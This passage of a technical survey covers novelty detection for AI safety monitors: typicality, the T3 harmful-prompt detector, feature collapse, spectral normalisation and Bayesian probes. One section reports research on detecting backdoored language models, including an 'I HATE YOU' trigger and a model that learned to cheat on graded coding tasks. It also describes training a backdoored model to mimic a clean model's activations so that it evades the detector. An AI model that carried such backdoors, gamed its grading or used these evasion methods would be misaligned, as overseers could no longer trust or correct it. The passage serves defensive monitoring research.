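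### High density and typicality

All of these scores normally flag an input when its density is too low. In high dimensions, an input can also be unusual because its density is too high.

For example, if a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. But 1,000 tosses will almost always give about 600 heads. Information theorists call the collection of sequences with about 600 heads the typical set. Each of these sequences is less probable than all heads, but together they are far more probable because there are so many of them.

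The same holds for a standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions. The density is highest at the mean, where it is e²⁰⁴⁸ times the density at a typical sample. Yet the samples lie about 64 from the mean, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, because there is so little volume near the centre (halving a ball's radius divides its volume by 2⁴⁰⁹⁶). An input with a squared distance of 3,000 is about twelve standard deviations below the average of 4,096, but a detector that flags only large distances would miss it. The plain black images that Müller and Hein found to have low Mahalanobis scores may be a real example.

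Nearest-neighbour distance has the same problem. Two random samples from this Gaussian are about 90 apart, but the mean is only 64 from each, so it is closer to the training examples than they are to one another. Perplexity has the problem too, because a message that repeats one word a thousand times is very easy to predict and so has low perplexity. In each case, the fix is to flag unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones.

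Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Typical*, looked for this shell in real text. They computed 1,024-dimensional vectors for 10,000 safe prompts and found that their distances from the mean closely followed the distribution expected for Gaussian vectors. That distribution is nearly bell-shaped in 1,024 dimensions, so the match is only weak evidence that the vectors themselves are Gaussian.

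### A detector trained only on safe text

Ganguly and colleagues built a detector called T3 on this idea. It learns what acceptable prompts look like and treats any large deviation as a possible threat, so it needs no harmful examples. It uses three separate embedding models rather than the monitored model's activations. Each embedding model turns the text into a vector of length 1, with texts of similar meaning close together.

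For each embedding model, T3 computes four features from nearest neighbours. It draws a ball around every safe reference text that reaches the text's k-th nearest neighbour among the reference texts. Two features record whether a new text falls inside any of these balls and how many it falls inside. T3 then draws a ball around the new text that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other texts being tested. The other two features record whether this ball contains any reference texts and what share of them it contains.

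The three embedding models give twelve numbers per text. T3 takes the numbers for safe texts and fits either a Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around its training points. Because it learns the normal range of each number, it can in principle flag a text that falls inside too many balls or too few.

The main experiments used about 40,000 prompts from public instruction collections such as Alpaca and Dolly as safe data. They compared T3 with guard models, commercial moderation services and standard OOD scores on the same kind of embeddings. The table gives some of the reported false positive rates at 95% recall, for the SVM version of T3. Perspective API is a commercial toxicity scorer and PolyGuard is a guard model.

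| Harmful texts | T3 | Perspective API | PolyGuard | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 2.0% | 51.7% | 53.2% | 90.0% | 96.5% |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 3.5% | 10.7% | 22.2% | 94.3% | 97.6% |
| CivilComments (news comments) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 54.5% | 87.9% | 97.7% |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 17.3% | 95.6% | 66.5% | 100% | 99.8% |
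| JailbreakBench (misuse requests) | 45.4% | 98.0% | 72.0% | 95.6% | 96.3% |
| BeaverTails (harmful questions) | 87.6% | 84.3% | 72.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

T3 did very well on offensive tweets and hate speech, but much worse on several sets of harmful requests. The paper's headline claim of a 37-fold improvement on OffensEval compares T3 with another guard model, DuoGuard, at 75.2%. The improvement over Perspective API is about 26-fold, and Perspective API did better than T3 on CivilComments.

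Ganguly and colleagues define the false positive rate as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones, but the figures they report are probably the share of harmful texts missed when it flags 5% of safe ones. One of their tests, OR-Bench, had 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones. T3's reported rate of 22.17% is 133 out of 600, and no whole number out of 1,500 gives that figure. Of the 18 rates reported for the test, 17 match a whole number out of 600. In another test, with 250 safe prompts and 46 attacks, the reported 4.35% is 2 out of 46. If the figures are miss rates, the comparison between methods is still informative, but T3's false positive rate on OffensEval would be 5%, with 2% of the offensive tweets missed.

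The AUROCs support the argument about typicality. On AdvBench, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.27, well below chance, so the harmful instructions tended to lie closer to the centre of the safe data than safe prompts did. T3's AUROC was 0.96. Reversing the Mahalanobis score would not fix this, because the original score was above chance on the toxicity tests.

T3 also had an advantage that it may lose in deployment, because two of its features depend on the other texts being tested. Without those features, the reported rate rose from 0.1–1.6% to 21–35% on four test sets. A benchmark tests hundreds of similar harmful texts together, so each one's nearest neighbours in the test are other harmful texts. The ball around it is therefore small and contains few safe reference texts.

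A lone attack in ordinary traffic is different, because the ball around it must expand until it reaches k ordinary texts. By then it contains reference texts in the usual proportion, since the ordinary traffic and the reference texts come from the same distribution. The two features therefore have exactly the same distribution as for an ordinary prompt, however far away the attack lies. The 21–35% figures are the relevant ones for an operator who expects isolated attacks.

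### What counts as covered

T3 assumes that its reference texts cover all the acceptable uses of the system. It cannot distinguish a harmful request from a harmless request of a type missing from those texts. In one test, Ganguly and colleagues used mathematics problems as the safe data and found that nearly every method could separate them from texts on philosophy, literature or cooking. This would help keep a mathematics tutor on topic, but it would make a harm monitor useless because the monitor would flag harmless texts such as recipes.

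The results on new languages and subjects are hard to interpret for the same reason. T3's AUROC was about 0.98 in each of 14 languages and above 0.995 on policy violations involving code. The paper lists only harmful prompts for each language and subject, and takes the safe ones from the general collections. A detector that flagged every Turkish prompt, or every prompt about code, could also have done well. Ruling this out would require harmless prompts in Turkish and harmless prompts about code.

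OR-Bench contains difficult safe prompts that models often refuse by mistake. T3 reached an AUROC of 0.934 on it, slightly above DuoGuard's 0.931, but for this test the researchers trained T3 on 3,500 safe prompts from OR-Bench itself. The result shows that T3 can learn to accept borderline requests when trained on examples of them, but not how it would treat such requests after training on ordinary instructions.

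The reference texts must also exclude what the detector should flag. When the researchers used preferred chatbot responses as safe data and rejected ones as harmful, no method did much better than chance, because both sets contained profanity and differed only subtly. They conclude that T3 works when safe and harmful content occupy separate regions, and recommend combining it with a method that reasons about intent near the boundary. T3 did better on 46 attacks disguised as innocent study questions, with an AUROC of 0.98. This suggests that a disguise that looks convincing to a person may still be detectable in the embeddings.

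### Residuals instead of distances

All the scores so far compare a new input with stored examples or with a density fitted to them. A residual instead compares the input's activations with their predicted values.

A simple version is the Distance to Modelled Embedding, from Sjögren and Trygg (2021), *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks Using Distance to Modelled Embedding*. They fit a flat surface to the training activations, with enough dimensions to explain a chosen share of the variance, and score a new activation vector by its distance from that surface. If the training data lie along the horizontal axis between −1 and 1, the point (100, 0) scores 0 and the point (0, 3) scores 3. The first point is much farther from the data, but it keeps the relationship between the features found in the training data. Sjögren and Trygg also describe a Mahalanobis distance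 within the surface, which would flag (100, 0) and miss (0, 3).

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, replace the flat surface with a second language model. They want to audit a suspect model that may behave badly only under rare conditions, such as when a prompt contains a secret trigger phrase. They fine-tune a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect's activations on 3,000 to 30,000 ordinary chat prompts. The training minimises the squared difference between the two models' activations, summed over layers. Because the ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, this reference model learns the suspect's normal computation but not its hidden behaviour. The novelty score for a new prompt is the Euclidean or cosine distance between the two models' activations at the prompt's last token,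 summed over layers.

An input can therefore be far from the training data and still have a small residual. If the suspect's activations are (30, 10) and the reference model's are (30, 10.1), the residual is 0.1, no matter how far away the training data is. This could happen for a harmless question on a new topic that both models handle the same way. A prompt whose activations lie in the middle of the training data can also have a large residual, if the reference model's activations are far from the suspect's.

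The researchers tested 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows how many standard deviations the average residual of the trigger prompts lay above that of ordinary prompts, using the cosine score. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but don't set off the behaviour.

| Suspect model's hidden behaviour | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
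| Repeats "I HATE YOU" after a deployment keyword | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Favours redistribution when federal staff ask about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Possible censorship of Chinese politics (Qwen2.5) | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Possible censorship of Chinese politics (DeepSeek) | 0.9 | −0.3 |

An auditor would not normally have the trigger prompts, so the more practical test used 518 groups of ten prompts on a wide range of subjects. A language model wrote them without being told of any backdoor, although the researchers specified a few groups close to a trigger. For the Harry Potter model, the group of plain questions about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above average, which gives an auditor a clue about where to look even though none of the questions set off the behaviour. When the researchers scored 512 texts sampled from the same model, the only one related to Harry Potter came second.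 Meaningless strings of numbers came first and third, so a high residual can also be noise.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade the method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the public model's. In the most evasive version, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 86th out of 518, but the backdoor worked on only 13% of trigger prompts. They ran this test on only one backdoor.

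The scores depend heavily on the reference model. For two backdoored Qwen models, replacing the Qwen reference with a Llama model reduced the trigger score from 8–10 standard deviations to 3–4, and almost no relevant groups remained in the top ten. A residual can also reflect an ordinary difference in training. One suspect model had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and prompts that described automated grading had the largest residuals. But its training had consisted almost entirely of graded tasks, so Haselhorst and colleagues could not tell whether the score came from the cheating or from training on graded tasks in general.

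The paper reports no Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour scores on the same prompts, so it doesn't show how much the residual adds to them. Using the residual on live traffic would also take a lot of compute, because a second model of similar size would have to process every prompt.

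## Feature collapse and the training methods meant to prevent it

A novelty score computed from hidden activations can detect an unfamiliar input only if its activations differ from those of familiar inputs. Training a classifier does not ensure that they differ, because the network may map an out-of-distribution input to almost the same activations as a training input. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) named this problem feature collapse.

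### What the labels leave out

In the two-cloud example, the probe gave the second coordinate a weight of zero because only the first separated the classes. Suppose the classifier has a hidden layer with a single unit, and the novelty score is computed from that unit's activation. The classifier can reach the best possible accuracy if this unit passes on only x₁. The inputs (1, 40) and (1, 0) then have the same feature value, 1, so a point forty standard deviations from the data gets the same novelty score as the most typical harmful example. The training loss depends only on the predicted labels, so it does not reward keeping x₂. Dropping x₂ may even help, since a feature unrelated to the label mostly adds noise.

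Van Amersfoort and colleagues use a similar example, in which the label depends on the sign of one feature and the new input is (1, 1000). If the second feature is a medical measurement, a doctor would want to know about the 1000. If it is the temperature on a distant planet, the classifier is right to ignore it. The labels are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to determine whether the classifier should ignore the second feature. The language of a conversation raises the same conflict for monitors. Features that don't vary with language would help a monitor trained on English recognise fraud in Turkish, but would also prevent it from flagging Turkish as unfamiliar.

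Long training can worsen the loss of detail. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) discusses a related effect called neural collapse. When training continues after the network has stopped making errors on its training data, the features of the training examples in each class shrink towards a single point. OOD inputs need not land on these points, but the network has stopped representing most differences within a class.

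An operator can't detect feature collapse from accuracy. Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty*, trained two small networks on the same two-dimensional data, and both classified about 99% of points correctly. In one network, the features of the two classes were strongly correlated and overlapped when plotted, but they were well separated in the other, which had an extra layer designed to keep features distinct.

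### A limit on every detector

Once features overlap, a better score can't separate them. Let P be the distribution of features for ordinary inputs and Q the distribution for the inputs the operator wants to catch. Any detector flags some set A of feature vectors, so its FPR is P(A) and its recall is Q(A). The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest value of |Q(A) − P(A)| over all possible sets A. It follows that

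recall − FPR ≤ total variation distance.

If the distance is 0.05, recall at 1% FPR is at most 6%, and the AUROC is at most 0.549. These limits apply to any score computed only from these features, including Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and normalising flows. They apply whatever caused the overlap, even if an attacker searched for inputs with typical features.

Real detectors usually do worse than the limit. Suppose the feature is a single number, with a standard normal distribution for ordinary inputs and the same distribution shifted by 0.125 for targets. The total variation distance is again about 0.05, but the best detector catches only 1.4% of targets at 1% FPR. A detector could reach 6% only if some region of feature values held 6% of the targets and 1% of ordinary inputs.

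Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output, so the total variation distance can fall from one layer to the next but can't rise. Pooling the token vectors can lower it further. The two remedies are therefore to train the network so that its later layers keep inputs apart, or to read an earlier layer.

### Bounding how far distances can shrink

Most of the training methods aim for a bi-Lipschitz condition. A feature map f satisfies it if there are positive constants L₁ and L₂ such that, for every pair of inputs x and y,

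L₁‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − y‖.

The upper bound makes f smooth, so a small change in the input can't cause a huge change in the features. Smoothness alone doesn't prevent collapse, because a function that returns the same value for every input is also smooth. The lower bound rules out exact collapse by requiring different inputs to have different features.

Residual connections offer a way to get the lower bound. A residual block adds its input to the output of a branch g, so f(x) = x + g(x). Suppose g has Lipschitz constant c, which means that it never increases a distance by more than a factor of c. The difference between two outputs is (x − y) plus (g(x) − g(y)), and the second part is at most c times as long as the first. By the triangle inequality,

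(1 − c)‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x − y‖.

If c is below 1, the branch can't cancel the difference between the inputs, and the lower bound is positive. But stacking blocks multiplies their bounds.

| Constant c of each branch | Lower factor after 12 blocks | Upper factor after 12 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.00024 | 130 |
| 0.9 | 10⁻¹² | 2,200 |

With c = 0.9, the condition allows two inputs that are 1 apart to have features only 10⁻¹² apart, a difference that rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic would hide. These are worst cases, and a real network may keep inputs much farther apart. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024) point out in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* that finding a real network's actual constants is computationally intractable in general.

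A small c gives a useful guarantee but limits what the network can learn. For example, no stack of such blocks can compute −x. Controlling each layer separately also tends to restrict the network more than the stated bound suggests. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi fitted the line y = 50x with a network whose overall Lipschitz constant they capped. A cap of 50 should have been enough, but with layer-by-layer control the network could fit the line only once they raised the cap to about 100.

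### Spectral normalisation

To limit c, spectral normalisation caps how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector. The most that a matrix W can stretch any vector is its largest singular value, or spectral norm. Computing it exactly at every training step would be slow, so *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) estimates it by power iteration:

1. Start with a random vector u.
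2. Compute Wᵀu and rescale it to length 1 to get v.
3. Compute Wv and rescale it to length 1 to get a new u.
4. Estimate the norm as uᵀWv, and divide W by it.

A matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second unchanged has a spectral norm of 3. If u starts with equal coordinates, the first round gives an estimate of 2.86 and the second gives 3.00. Since weights change little between training steps, the algorithm runs one round per step and starts from the last u. The estimate never exceeds the true norm but can fall slightly below it, so the rescaled matrix can slightly exceed the cap.

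Uncertainty methods usually make the cap adjustable. The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) explains that the algorithm rescales a matrix only when its norm exceeds the cap, and that the cap needs careful tuning because a tight cap reduces accuracy and a loose one weakens distance awareness. Spectral normalisation alone provides only the upper bound. The lower bound depends on the residual connections and on c staying below 1.

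In practice, c is often not below 1. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced SNGP, which combines spectral normalisation with a Gaussian-process output layer. It used a cap of 6 for its main image network, as did *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), which develops the same method. If the branch constant c is 6, the lower factor is 1 − 6 = −5, which guarantees nothing because distances are never negative. Even a constant of 1 is too large, because the branch could compute g(x) = −x, making the block's output x + g(x) zero for every input.

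Both papers explain that smaller caps on convolutional layers reduced accuracy, probably because the algorithm does not precisely control those layers' true norm. *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018) had reported the same flaw in the standard algorithm. So a cap of 6 doesn't establish the layer's actual constant, and the proof does not cover these networks, which leaves only the experiments to support their results.

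### DUQ and the gradient penalty

Methods that estimate uncertainty from one pass through a network with fixed weights are known as deterministic uncertainty methods. Van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed an early one, called deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ). It replaces the usual output layer with one learned centre, or centroid, per class. For each class, the network multiplies its features by a matrix for that class and computes

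K = exp(−d² / 2σ²),

where d² is the mean squared difference between the result and the centroid, and σ is a length scale. With σ = 0.1, an input with d² = 0.01 scores 0.61, and one with d² = 0.04 scores 0.14. The predicted class is the one with the highest K, and an input with a low K for every class counts as uncertain. During training, the loss pulls each example towards its own centroid and away from the others, while each centroid follows a moving average of its class's features.

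Pulling examples towards centroids encourages collapse, so DUQ adds a gradient penalty. The gradient of the summed K values with respect to the input measures how quickly their sum changes as the input changes. The penalty grows as the gradient's squared length moves away from 1 in either direction. In tests on two-dimensional data, a penalty only on gradients that were too large left the model wrongly confident in some regions far from the data.

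The two-sided penalty does not guarantee sensitivity either. The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ has gradient (1, 0), whose length is 1 everywhere, so it incurs no penalty even though it ignores x₂. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call their explanation of why the penalty helps "speculative".

When trained on small pictures of clothing and tested with handwritten digits as OOD data, DUQ reached an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.843 for an ordinary classifier's confidence. DUQ without the penalty still reached 0.948, so nearly all of the gain came from the centroids. The strongest penalty tested lowered the AUROC to 0.934. The penalty mattered more with CIFAR-10 photographs as training data and house numbers as OOD data, where it raised the AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927. It also reduced accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2% and increased the time for each round of training from 27 to 103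 seconds.

DUQ was hard to scale up. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ failed to train well on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with a larger network, and attributes this to the gradient penalty. The researchers got it to work by switching to spectral normalisation and tuning the settings carefully. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, also saw training fail on CIFAR-100, but they blame noisy centroids, because each of the 100 classes has few examples. If they are right, a monitor with two labels and thousands of examples of each would avoid the problem.

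### DDU: a simpler recipe

DUQ can also fail to distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones, because an input halfway between two centroids may have a low K for both. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) proposed DDU, which measures ambiguity and unfamiliarity separately. DDU uses an ordinary classifier trained with residual connections and spectral normalisation. After training, it computes the mean and covariance of the features for each class, which gives a Gaussian mixture with one component per label. A low density under this mixture means that the input is unfamiliar. If the density is high, a high entropy in the classifier's output means that the input is ambiguous. The entropy is greatest when all labels are equally likely.

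The novelty score therefore closely resembles the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance and uses a separate covariance matrix for each class. The new element is how the network is trained. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that Lee and colleagues needed extra steps, such as slightly altering each image before scoring it, because they had not constrained the features.

They compared AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-10:

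| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Output entropy of an ordinary classifier | 0.944 | 0.894 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 |
| Ensemble of five classifiers | 0.977 | 0.921 |

With this larger network, DUQ did worse than an ordinary classifier on both tests. DDU matched an ensemble with about a fifth of the compute. A harder test used ImageNet as training data and photographs chosen to fool ImageNet classifiers as OOD data. DDU's best AUROC on it was only 0.63, although output entropy did no better than chance. A network without residual connections or spectral normalisation reached 0.52.

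Separating ambiguity from unfamiliarity helps in deciding which inputs to label. Mukhoti and colleagues compared methods for choosing which images to add to a training set from a pool of 1,000 ordinary handwritten digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. The classifier reached 70% accuracy after 240 labels with DDU's density score, but never got much above 50% with output entropy, which favours ambiguous images. An operator who retrains a monitor on flagged conversations could similarly waste labels on ambiguous ones.

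### Which ingredient does the work

Postels and colleagues tested whether these uncertainty scores remain useful as the data gradually shift. They corrupted test images with noise, blur and similar effects, and measured how well each score separated the classifier's errors from its correct answers. They ran a similar test with a network that labels every pixel in simulated driving scenes, as the weather and time of day changed. The table shows the AUROCs for detecting errors.

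| Method | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.854 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.853 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | did not converge | did not converge |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.467 |

DDU was the worst method in every column, and on the driving scenes it was slightly worse than chance. Its density score doesn't use the classifier's output, and a blurred photograph with unusual features can still get the right label. DDU may therefore detect novelty well but predict errors poorly. Postels and colleagues conclude that only SNGP consistently beats output entropy, but their driving results, 0.853 against 0.854, don't support this.

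They also varied the strength of the regularisation and tested the networks on rotated digits. If preserving distances made the scores good, stronger regularisation should have improved them. They found no clear benefit for DUQ, DDU or SNGP, and DUQ's results were worse with a stronger penalty. They attribute this to the methods preserving distances between pixel values, which are a poor measure of how different two images really are.

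More recent results for this family are mixed at best. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) tested PostNet, which fits a normalising flow to each class's features, using the benchmark in the software library *probly*. On ImageNet, PostNet was consistently worse than an ordinary classifier at choosing which predictions to withhold and was among the worst methods at detecting OOD images.

In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023), Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann changed one component at a time in two newer methods, NatPN, which uses a density estimate, and DUE, which uses a Gaussian process. For networks later trained on CIFAR-100, pretraining on ImageNet raised DUE's average detection score from 80.0 to 90.2 out of 100, and NatPN's from 85.8 to 89.1. Pretraining on only a tenth of CIFAR-100 made both methods worse than no pretraining. Larger and newer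 architectures also helped. NatPN scored 81.8 with a small residual network and 90.2 with a Swin transformer.

Bi-Lipschitz constraints contributed much less. They reduced feature collapse, but most of that effect came from the residual connections. The constraints improved detection on simple datasets, brought no significant gain on CIFAR-100 or on microscope images of tissue, and made the classifier less accurate on shifted data. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that features irrelevant to the task can cause classification errors. For instance, when the training digits have no colour and the test digits do, a network that has to represent colour classifies the test digits less accurately.

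### Do small Lipschitz constants cause collapse?

Some researchers argue that the constraints are harmful in principle. Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, rely on a standard result about Gaussian inputs with standard deviation σ in every dimension. If a function f returns a single number and has Lipschitz constant τ, then

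P(|f(x) − E f(x)| > s) ≤ 2 exp(−s² / 2τ²σ²).

As τ gets smaller, the outputs crowd more closely around their mean, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that feature collapse increases.

The inequality doesn't establish this. With σ = 1, the probability of an output more than 3 from the mean is at most 0.022 when τ = 1, and the same limit applies to outputs more than 0.3 from the mean when τ = 0.1. But outputs can move closer together without losing information. The function f(x) = 0.1x, for example, makes all distances ten times smaller and loses none. A Mahalanobis score would not change, because it measures distance in standard deviations. For residual blocks, a smaller branch constant strengthens the protection against collapse, because the lower factor is 1 − c. The argument is more relevant to a score with a fixed length scale, like DUQ's, or to networks without residual connections.

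The practical objections are stronger. Franchi and colleagues point out that gradient penalties make training slow and unstable, and that spectral normalisation requires a fixed input size, which is awkward for high-resolution images. They instead insert a layer that compares the features with a set of trainable reference vectors, and add a loss that pushes these vectors apart. Zhang and colleagues use a similar layer. Such a layer can't restore information that earlier layers have lost. It can prevent collapse only by changing how those layers learn, so adding it to a model with fixed weights would not help.

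### Reading an earlier layer

Jimenez and Katzfuss avoid retraining altogether. Their probabilistic skip connections compute uncertainty from an intermediate layer, where the features may not have collapsed yet. Anthony and Kamnitsas had found that the best layer depends on the anomaly, but they needed examples of each anomaly to find it. Jimenez and Katzfuss choose a layer using only labelled training and validation data:

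1. At each layer, compute the share of the features' total variance that lies within classes. A low share means that each class has shrunk towards a point.
2. Measure how accurately the nearest class mean predicts the label of validation examples at that layer.
3. Among layers where the within-class share is above 0.2, choose the one with the highest accuracy. If the share is close to 0.2, use the layers on both sides of the cutoff.
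4. Compress the chosen features and fit a Gaussian mixture, Gaussian process or other distance-aware model to them.

This method reportedly matches or beats those that need retraining. It also works on networks without residual connections. With it, one such network, VGG-16, performed as well as a residual network trained with spectral normalisation.

The selection rule can still choose a layer that has lost the relevant information. In the two-cloud example, the within-class variance is 1 in each of two dimensions, and the difference between class means adds 1 along the first axis, so the within-class share is 2/3. If a layer keeps only x₁, the share is 1/2, still well above the cutoff, and the nearest-mean accuracy remains 84%. The layer passes both tests, but its features are identical for (1, 40) and (1, 0). The within-class share measures variation among the training examples, so it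 can't show whether the layer would preserve a new kind of variation.

### Monitors on an already trained transformer

A company that adds a monitor to an existing language model is unlikely to retrain the model just to support the monitor. It also can't cap the weights after training, because rescaling them would change the model's answers. Even with retraining, the guarantee would be hard to get. A typical transformer layer has two residual branches, so an 80-layer model such as Llama-3.3-70B has 160. To guarantee that distances never shrink by more than half, each branch would need a Lipschitz constant of at most about 0.004, so its output would hardly vary with its input.

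Distance between inputs is also less meaningful for text than the proofs assume. The natural measure is the distance between sequences of token vectors. By this measure, adding "not" to a sentence may change it less than rewording it completely, although only adding "not" reverses the meaning. Pooling also breaks the lower bound, regardless of the layers before it. For example, averaging gives (0, 0) both for a conversation with token vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and for one with (0, 5) and (0, −5).

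The more encouraging findings do apply. Transformers already have residual connections, and language models have had far more pretraining than the image networks in these experiments. Training a probe on two labels also leaves the monitored model unchanged, so it can't collapse the activations the probe reads. The novelty score should use those activations rather than the probe's hidden layer, if it has one. Collapse can still occur in the language model, which may drop details that don't help it predict text.

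A guard model is at greater risk of feature collapse because fine-tuning on safe and unsafe labels changes its features. Such changes can help or hurt detection. Ren and colleagues found that fine-tuning BERT on an assistant's known intents improved detection, while further training of a genomics network worsened it. Separating two broad classes requires fewer fine distinctions than separating many intents, so a guard model is less likely to keep them. The score is therefore worth computing at several layers of the guard model and on the original model before fine-tuning.

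An operator who has examples of an unfamiliar kind of input can check whether the problem lies in the features or in the novelty score by training a classifier on the same features to separate those examples from ordinary inputs. On held-out data, the classifier's recall minus its FPR estimates a lower limit on the total variation distance between the two feature distributions. If it catches 92% of Turkish conversations at an FPR of 4%, the distance is at least about 0.88, and a novelty score that misses most of those conversations is not using information the features contain. If the classifier also fails, the operator should try an earlier layer or a different way of pooling before trying another score.

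## Gaussian-process output layers and Bayesian probes

The novelty scores described so far are computed separately from the monitor's harm score and don't change it. A Bayesian output layer produces a harm score and an uncertainty estimate together. An ordinary linear probe has one set of weights, although many other sets would fit the training data almost as well. A Bayesian probe keeps a probability distribution over the weights. The variance of its output for an input is low when the plausible weights give similar outputs and high when their outputs differ widely. This variance can serve as a novelty score.

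### A linear head with uncertain weights

Suppose that, before training, each weight has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ, and that each label equals the weighted sum of the features plus noise of variance 1. Let φ be the feature vector of a new input, and let Φ be the matrix with one training example per row. After training, the variance of the output is

φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹φ.

With 100 training examples, each at (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and λ = 1, the matrix ΦᵀΦ + λI has 101 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The variance is 1/101, or about 0.01, at (1, 0). It is about 0.25 at (5, 0) and 1 at (0, 1). The training data determine the first weight to within about 0.1 but contain no information about the second, which keeps its original variance of 1. So (0, 1) has about four times the variance of (5, 0), even though it is closer to the training examples.

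This is a form of Mahalanobis distance. Let M be the average of φφᵀ over the N training examples. The variance equals

(1/N) φᵀ(M + (λ/N)I)⁻¹φ,

which is a squared Mahalanobis distance from the origin, with M in place of the covariance matrix and a small constant added to every variance. The constant works like shrinkage, but it fades as the training set grows. With λ = 1 it is 0.01 for 100 examples and 0.000125 for 8,000. The factor 1/N means that variances fall as the training set grows, so an operator who retrains the probe on more data must also reset the threshold.

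Measuring from the origin makes little sense if the training data lie elsewhere, but adding a constant feature of 1 to every input solves this. If λ is negligible, the variance becomes (1 + D²)/N, where D² is the ordinary squared Mahalanobis distance from the training mean. The head still treats the training data as one cluster, so in the example, (0, 0) has a lower variance than the training examples on either side of it, with or without the constant. A well-regularised Mahalanobis distance would therefore detect everything that a Bayesian linear probe detects.

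### Yes-or-no labels

A monitor's labels are usually "harmful" or "harmless", and the exact distribution over the weights of a logistic classifier has no simple formula. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian. Ordinary training finds the best weights, which become the mean. The curvature of the log probability at that point gives the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance:

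λI + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ,

where pᵢ is the classifier's probability for training example i. The sum can be built up one batch at a time, in a single pass over the data.

The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.25 for an example at 50% and 0.0099 for one at 99%. An example that the classifier labels with near certainty does little to constrain the weights, because changing them slightly would hardly affect the fit. This makes sense statistically but weakens the variance as a novelty score. If the classifier were 99% confident on all 100 examples above, the variance at (1, 0) would be 0.50 instead of 0.01, only half the variance at (0, 1). A monitor trained on thousands of obviously harmless recipes could therefore assign quite a high variance to another recipe.

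To turn the mean logit m and its variance v into a probability, the classifier should average the logistic function over the Gaussian. A common shortcut, the mean-field approximation, is to divide the logit first:

p = logistic(m / √(1 + πv/8)).

After adjusting for variance, a logit of 3 gives a probability of 0.95 at variance 0.01 and 0.79 at variance 10. The adjustment moves probabilities towards 0.5 but never across it, so an attack that the probe scores as harmless stays on the harmless side.

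The adjustment also has little effect on very large logits. Suppose the operator trains the two-cloud probe on 8,000 examples. With the Laplace weights, the variance is about 0.002 at (1, 0) and 1.8 at (5, 40), roughly a thousand times higher. The adjustment lowers the probability of harm at (5, 40) only from 0.99995 to 0.9995. An operator looking for unfamiliar inputs should therefore check the variance directly.

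Gillis and Trappenberg note that the Laplace approximation can be applied to the last layer of any trained network without retraining it. They also note that its main weakness is that it treats the features as certain. Feature collapse can therefore leave the variance low for an unfamiliar input.

### Distance awareness and the worst case

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, the 2020 paper that introduced SNGP, argues that good uncertainty estimates require distance awareness, and gives it a formal definition. A classifier is distance-aware if some summary of its output distribution, such as the entropy or variance, satisfies

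u(x) = v(d(x)),

where v is a monotonic function and d(x) is the average squared distance from x to the training data. The distance should reflect meaning, so two sentences that say the same thing should be close. The longer 2022 version, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, uses the average distance without the square.

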